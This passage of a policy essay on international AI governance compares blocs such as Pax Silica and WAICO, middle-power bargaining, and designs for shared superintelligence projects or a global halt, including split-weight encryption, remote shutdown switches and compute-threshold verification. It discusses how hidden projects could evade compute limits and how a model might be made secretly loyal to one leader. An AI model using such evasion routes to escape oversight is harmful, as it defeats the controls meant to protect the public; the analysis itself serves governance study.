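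The games give no reliable figure for how often countries would split into blocs. The paper describes patterns that facilitators noticed rather than analysing a controlled sample. A game in which the United States and China are the main governments also leaves little room for a third group to form, or for a country like Singapore to deal with both sides. The players know the exercise is about the dangers of AI, and they don't risk losing a real election or war if they choose badly. The facilitators decide how fast AI advances and what goes wrong, so their expectations shape the story.

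The games are better evidence of what people overlook. If experienced officials playing them repeatedly sign an agreement before discovering that they can't check it, officials may make the same mistake in real negotiations. That finding doesn't depend on the exact number of games in which it happened.

### Fewer racers, or angrier ones

One argument for blocs is that they reduce the number of competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, having fewer competitors lowers the risk, unless hostility rises enough to cancel the benefit.

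Pax Silica has done little so far to reduce the number of serious competitors, because its members other than the United States were not close to building superintelligence. The leading American companies still compete with one another. To get the benefit in the model, a coalition would have to merge projects or set a common speed for them.

Pax Silica may already have increased hostility. China sees a group of countries organising to limit its access to technology, and the November rule will strengthen that impression. The same measures protect the American lead, but Pax Silica's documents don't require the United States to use any of that lead to improve safety.

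More members also create more opportunities for leaks. Suppose an American company runs a model in ten member countries, and spies have a 5% chance of stealing its weights in each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With two countries, it would be about 10%. American cloud companies could reduce the danger by keeping the weights in the United States and letting partners use the model over the internet, but the partners would then depend even more on those companies.

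A member can also free-ride on the coalition, enjoying its protection and leaving others to catch smugglers while its own companies earn money from Chinese customers. American officials have cases like the Megaspeed affair in mind. The United States can free-ride too, by asking its partners to give up Chinese business while its own companies keep their exemptions and gain new customers.

The case that blocs make the race safer is currently weaker than the case against it, because the existing groups pool too little to reduce the number of competitors. It would be stronger if the countries with serious projects merged them under common safety rules. Even then, a bloc of all these countries except China would leave two competitors with strong reasons to distrust each other.

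### What an agreement between blocs would need

An agreement between the United States and China alone could cover most frontier AI today, because their companies build nearly all of it. Other countries would still matter, because a company that wanted to escape the limits could train its model abroad, as Moonshot did in Thailand. An agreement between blocs would have to settle several questions that two governments could leave aside.

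An agreement between the two blocs would need to specify which countries each leader is responsible for. The United States cannot simply promise that India will comply, and Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. If Thailand hosted a forbidden training run for a Chinese company, the parties would have to decide whether Thailand, China or the company was responsible. Without such a rule, each leader could use its partners to do what it had promised not to do.

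Inspectors would need access to data centres in many countries, each with its own laws on trade secrets and privacy. They could start from the chip rule, which already requires exporters to ask foreign data centres who their customers are. The same questions could help reveal a large training run that broke an agreement. But China would not trust information that only the United States collected, and the host countries might object to being watched by both. An international body could collect the information instead, if both powers accepted the results.

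Members would also need a reason to approve a treaty. If the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration and the 29 founders of WAICO all had to ratify it, 39 governments could delay it or demand something in return. A country that had given up Chinese customers for Pax Silica might feel cheated if the United States then reached a deal with China that ignored those losses. The United States and China could avoid most of this by signing first and inviting the others to join, with access to chips as the reward. That would be faster, but it would treat middle powers more as places to inspect than as partners.

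### What middle powers can bargain with

The countries with the best bargaining position are those that make something neither superpower can soon replace. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. A government that delayed these supplies could slow both American and Chinese developers.

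It would suffer serious harm by doing so. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and the Netherlands would be hurting its own most valuable company. American export law also covers many foreign products made with American technology, and under the November rule it still covers advanced chips. A threat by one country is therefore not very convincing. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan acted together, the United States could not punish them all without damaging its own AI industry. But their interests differ, and Taiwan in particular can hardly risk a dispute with the United States, its main protector.

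Europe's bargaining strength comes from its customers. A company that wants to sell a frontier model there has to follow the AI Act, wherever it built the model. The EU could require proof that a developer had tested the model for loss of control before release, and many companies would probably run one set of tests for the whole world. This does not help with a system that a company uses only for its own research, which may be the most dangerous kind. A developer could also stay out of the European market if it thought a head start was worth more.

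Countries that both sides want can ask for something in return for joining. Kazakhstan has a place in each group, and Indonesia is a founding member of WAICO and has nickel that Pax Silica's members need. So far such countries have mostly asked for investment and access to chips. They could also ask for safety measures, such as having the United States and China use their incident channel to warn any other country whose networks are under attack.

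All of this bargaining power could fade. Chipmaking machines and customers matter as long as AI companies need foreign factories and revenue. But they would matter much less to a country whose AI could design its own machines and run its own industry. On Amadori and colleagues' assumptions, a middle power that waits until a superpower is close to superintelligence will have nothing left to withhold.

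## Proposals for one shared project or a shared halt

Middle powers mostly use their bargaining strength to ask for chips and investment. They could instead ask for a share in building superintelligence, or for an agreement that nobody will build it yet. Researchers have designed both kinds of arrangement, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists about ten proposals from 2023 and 2024 alone. Governments have adopted none of them, so the best evidence of how one might work comes from joint projects in other fields.

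### How CERN, ITER and Intelsat shared the work

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a favourite model for a shared project. Twelve governments founded it in 1954. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, so Germany covers about a fifth of the budget, but each country has one vote on the governing council. To spread contracts among members, CERN lets a firm from a country that has won little work take a contract by matching the lowest bid, provided the firm's original bid was at most 20% higher.

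CERN shares credit widely. In 2015 its two largest experiments published a joint paper with more than 5,000 authors. Sharing was easy partly because CERN has few secrets, since its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. A laboratory that built superintelligence would have to hide its most important results, even from some of the countries that paid for them.

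ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, shows how slow a shared project can be. Fusion is difficult for anyone, but dividing the work among seven partners made it harder. The European Union pays about 45% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay about 9% each. Most of their contributions are finished parts, because each partner wants its own companies to learn how to build a reactor. European and South Korean firms are making sections of the same steel vessel, and engineers had to repair the first sections because their edges did not fit closely enough. The partners originally expected to start the reactor in about 2016, but under the 2024 plan, research will begin in 2034.

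Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, was much faster. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains how. President Kennedy announced the network in the same speech as the Moon landing and for a similar reason, although the United States already led in this technology. It could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over poorer countries, and a purely American system would have impressed them less.

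American negotiators reached a first agreement by August 1964, two years after Congress authorised the satellite network. They talked to only a few allies, kept the United Nations out, and promised to renegotiate later. Votes depended on each country's use of international telephone lines, which gave the United States 60.1% and guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many countries joined. Important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the Americans had to persuade some Europeans. Members received contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their firms were competitive on price and quality. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

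The United States later gave up much of this control. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped its vote at 40%. American negotiators had expected this and accepted it because they cared most about the early technical choices. Allies could not count on a similar concession in an AGI project. If AI made the United States steadily stronger, each year it would have less reason to renegotiate and its allies would have less power to insist.

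### Five designs

The least demanding design is a European laboratory. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a "CERN for AI", and the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is a blueprint for one. The laboratory would give leading researchers computing power and freedom to build AI that people can trust. In an earlier report, Pataki, Reddel and colleagues also urged the EU to pool its resources, at a reported cost of €30–35 billion over three years, about half of what Anthropic raised in its share sale.

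Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that only one laboratory in the world be allowed to develop advanced AI. Like the Acheson–Lilienthal report's Atomic Development Authority, it would have a monopoly on the dangerous work. Members would forbid everyone else to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. MAGIC would first build narrow systems, such as ones for medical research, and move on to general ones only after proving each step safe. The proposal contains no voting rule or budget. *Taking control* (2023), which also calls for MAGIC, adds that world leaders and AI experts would decide when an advance was safe.

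In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill drafted a treaty based on the history of Intelsat. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later.

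In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that countries regulate their own companies to common safety standards, share the benefits of AI, and deny advanced chips and cloud computing to countries that stay outside. The proposal does not include a shared laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency certify each country's regulations and that only certified countries be allowed to import advanced chips. It adds a joint project in which the United States and its allies could train the largest models.

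The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would move most of the world's frontier computing power into a few remote sites under a new international organisation. It adds the threat of sabotage described in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Members could switch the sites off remotely, and in an extreme case a state could bomb them. Under the plan, France, Britain and the EU would take the first steps, partly by warning other countries in advance which AI developments they would not tolerate.

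In the table, the row on credit is an inference from who would lead each project.

| | CERN for AI | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Chips for Peace | Multi-Sovereign strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU states and partners | All states that sign, ideally including the US and China | Nine founders; others can buy in | The US and allies, then most states that accept the rules | Willing states, starting in Europe |
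| Who holds the weights | The laboratory | The laboratory, on an isolated network | Founders, each with an encrypted part | Each company keeps its own | The new organisation |
| Who pays | Member governments | Members, with no set formula | Members, in proportion to their shares | Each state for its own rules; the biggest winners fund benefit-sharing | No set formula |
| Who votes | One vote per state, if it copies CERN | No set rule | By shares, with 52% for the US | States negotiate the standards | Member states; a large minority can order a halt |
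| Who gets the credit | Europe | All members | Mostly the US | Each country's companies | All members |
| Outsiders | Free to build their own | No advanced AI and no advanced chips | Benefits if they stop frontier training, otherwise no AI trade | No advanced chips or cloud computing | Pressure to join, backed by threats |

### Members as leaks and as inspectors

Every country that joins a laboratory gives spies another way in, as the British team at Los Alamos did for Klaus Fuchs. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thought a multilateral project might be unable to stop its technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. But member countries can also watch one another. If German and Japanese engineers help train a system, the United States will find it harder to make that system secretly loyal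 to an American president.

MAGIC's security would rely mostly on restricting access. Its scientists would work in separate compartments on a network cut off from the internet, and they would undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore. They admit that including many countries may conflict with security, and propose that many join the ban while few take part in the most advanced research. A country that had given up its own AI would then have to trust a laboratory it could not inspect.

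Intelsat for AGI is meant to combine the benefits of both. Each founder would hold one encrypted part of the weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) agreed. If spies again have a 5% chance of success in each country, they would have a 37% chance of stealing at least one of nine complete copies, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of stealing six parts.

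That protection covers only stored weights. A model has to be decrypted in some form to run, and half of the computing power would be in the United States. A spy in the data centre could steal the working copy, or the American government could seize it. The draft therefore gives the leaders of every founding country access to a switch that shuts the data centres down. The switch would stop a seizure only if the allies noticed in time and no copy had left the building.

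The Multi-Sovereign strategy would record everything its AI systems exchange with the outside world and share the resulting inventions among members. This would let members check each other closely, but the records would become worth stealing. Chips for Peace avoids the danger of a shared laboratory by leaving the weights with the companies, but its members see less of each other's work and depend on inspections and their own intelligence services.

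### Agreements to stop

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The single-sentence statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or who would stop a country that went ahead.

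The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a registered, monitored building. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the limits easier to evade, but people could keep using today's safe AI applications.

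MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares a shared halt to a defensive alliance, like those former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. MIRI sees shortcomings in the more usual comparison with treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. One difference is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons, while a halt would restrict the leading AI powers first. Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that those powers might still agree out of self-interest if they feared a disaster enough.

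### What inspectors could check

Larger training runs are easier for inspectors to find. The figures below assume that an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The largest run is at the limit above which Forethought's draft treaty would require members to get permission.

| Training run | H100 chips | Time needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
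| 10²⁷ operations | 100,000 | 9 to 10 months | 140 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | 1,000 | 29 days | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | 16 | 5 years | 22 kilowatts |

A site that draws 140 megawatts uses as much electricity as a small city, so satellites and grid records would reveal it. But to tell whether it was training a model or serving customers, inspectors would need access to the building or to records from the chips. A training run with 1,000 chips would fit in an ordinary commercial building, and 16 chips use about as much power as two or three electric cars charging at home.

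Chips are the best thing to count because so few companies make them. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to its buyer. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to track, since nobody has a complete list and smugglers have moved some. Special hardware might one day make it possible to prove what a chip has been used for without exposing trade secrets, but O'Keefe warns that nobody knows whether it could withstand a determined state.

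Better methods cannot be counted, and they weaken every limit on computing power. Suppose they cut the computing power needed for a given performance to a third each year, which is close to the historical rate. After three years, a training run would need only 1/27 as much. The 16 hidden chips would originally have taken five years to reach the limit, but they could then achieve the same performance in about ten weeks. To remain as strict, a treaty would have to lower its limit from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² operations, and it would soon restrict ordinary university research. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it longer to reason, which a limit on training does not cover.

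This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well. Inspectors could interview scientists, protect whistleblowers and look for experts who suddenly stop publishing. But a hidden project needs far fewer people than a bomb factory, and fewer still if AI does much of the research. A halt is therefore easiest to check in its first years, and would provide only a limited amount of extra time.

### Objections and the proposers' replies

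A monopoly on AGI could give whoever captured it more power than any government has ever had. Forethought lists this risk among the main drawbacks of a shared project compared with well-regulated private companies, and proposes the split weights, off switches and voting rules to address it. The United States alone would have the simple majority needed for ordinary decisions. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them.

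A weakness in the voting rule could let the United States pass the two-thirds test by itself. Companies may buy some of the 23% of shares reserved for later members, but their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 68%. Only the need for the founders' separate consent would then restrain it.

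The Multi-Sovereign strategy would let perhaps 30% of its members shut down computing sites, so that no majority could protect a dangerous project. With 40 members, 12 could do so. They could also use this power to extract concessions unrelated to safety. A higher threshold would make that harder, but it would also make it easier for a few powerful states to prevent a shutdown.

Critics also expect a joint project to be slow. Supporters of the Intelsat model can point to its quick start, but even two years of negotiation is far longer than the American lead of six to nine months. Forethought would build a new lead with much larger training runs, accepting that these would bring AGI sooner in return for control over when to stop. China might see such a project as the bid for dominance that Katzke and Futerman think could provoke an attack. Forethought lists racing or conflict with China as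 a drawback compared with a global project. The design would appeal mainly to people who trust the coalition to use its lead for safety and expect China to join or stand aside.

Supporters of every design except a simple European laboratory worry about cheating. O'Keefe proposes expelling any member that cheats and cutting off its supply of chips. He adds that members should not share benefits in a form that a departing country can keep. Online access to a model is safer in this respect than a shipment of chips, though it leaves the recipient more dependent. A member that already has enough chips, or makes its own, would fear expulsion less.

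A long halt also lets weaker countries catch up with the leaders, so more countries could build something dangerous if the agreement collapsed. The usual reply is to apply the same limits to every country's chips. That would keep weaker countries from copying the leaders' hardware, but not from learning the leaders' methods.

Finally, a halt or a monopoly might never end. Scientists may never agree that superintelligence is safe, and an institution that enforces a ban has reason to keep the ban in place. Forethought's treaty would be temporary, with a new agreement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A halt could have an expiry date too, although members would be tempted to prepare for a race as each date approached. Leaving early can be just as dangerous. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb three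 years later.

### Which designs late 2026 allows

A CERN for AI faces the fewest political obstacles. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June made Europe more eager for its own technology, and the Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE, the EU's planned resource for AI in science, could become the project's research hub. But the project lacks funding. Science|Business argues in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the Commission's plans fall far short of the CERN model. CERN itself agreed in October to develop an AI model for particle physics with Mistral, but disclosed no budget, according to *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026). A European laboratory could contribute to safety research, but it would not slow the American and Chinese companies.

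Parts of Chips for Peace already exist. The United States controls access to advanced chips, and the EU has binding safety rules. But the November chip rule covers only whether Chinese companies will use a data centre, not whether its owner tests models for loss of control. The United States could add such testing to its licence requirements, but it would have trouble demanding from others what it doesn't require at home, where the White House accord is voluntary.

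Intelsat for AGI would suit an American government that wants to stay in charge, and five of the project's nine proposed founders signed the San Francisco Declaration. However, the November chip rule, which also affected signatories, suggests that the government has little interest in sharing decisions. American companies can also raise enormous sums without money from allied governments, and would resist giving up their own frontier training. Cost-sharing might appeal to them more if investors stopped paying for ever larger models.

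Present conditions rule out MAGIC and the Multi-Sovereign strategy. Both need the leading powers to hand over their most valuable technology, and Trump opposes even international regulation of it. European threats to attack American data centres would also endanger the alliance that protects Europe.

A halt led by the United States and China is also out of reach, since neither government is publicly seeking one. A serious accident could change their minds. But the methods a hidden project could use keep improving, so a later halt would need a much lower limit on computing power to hold AI capabilities to the same level.
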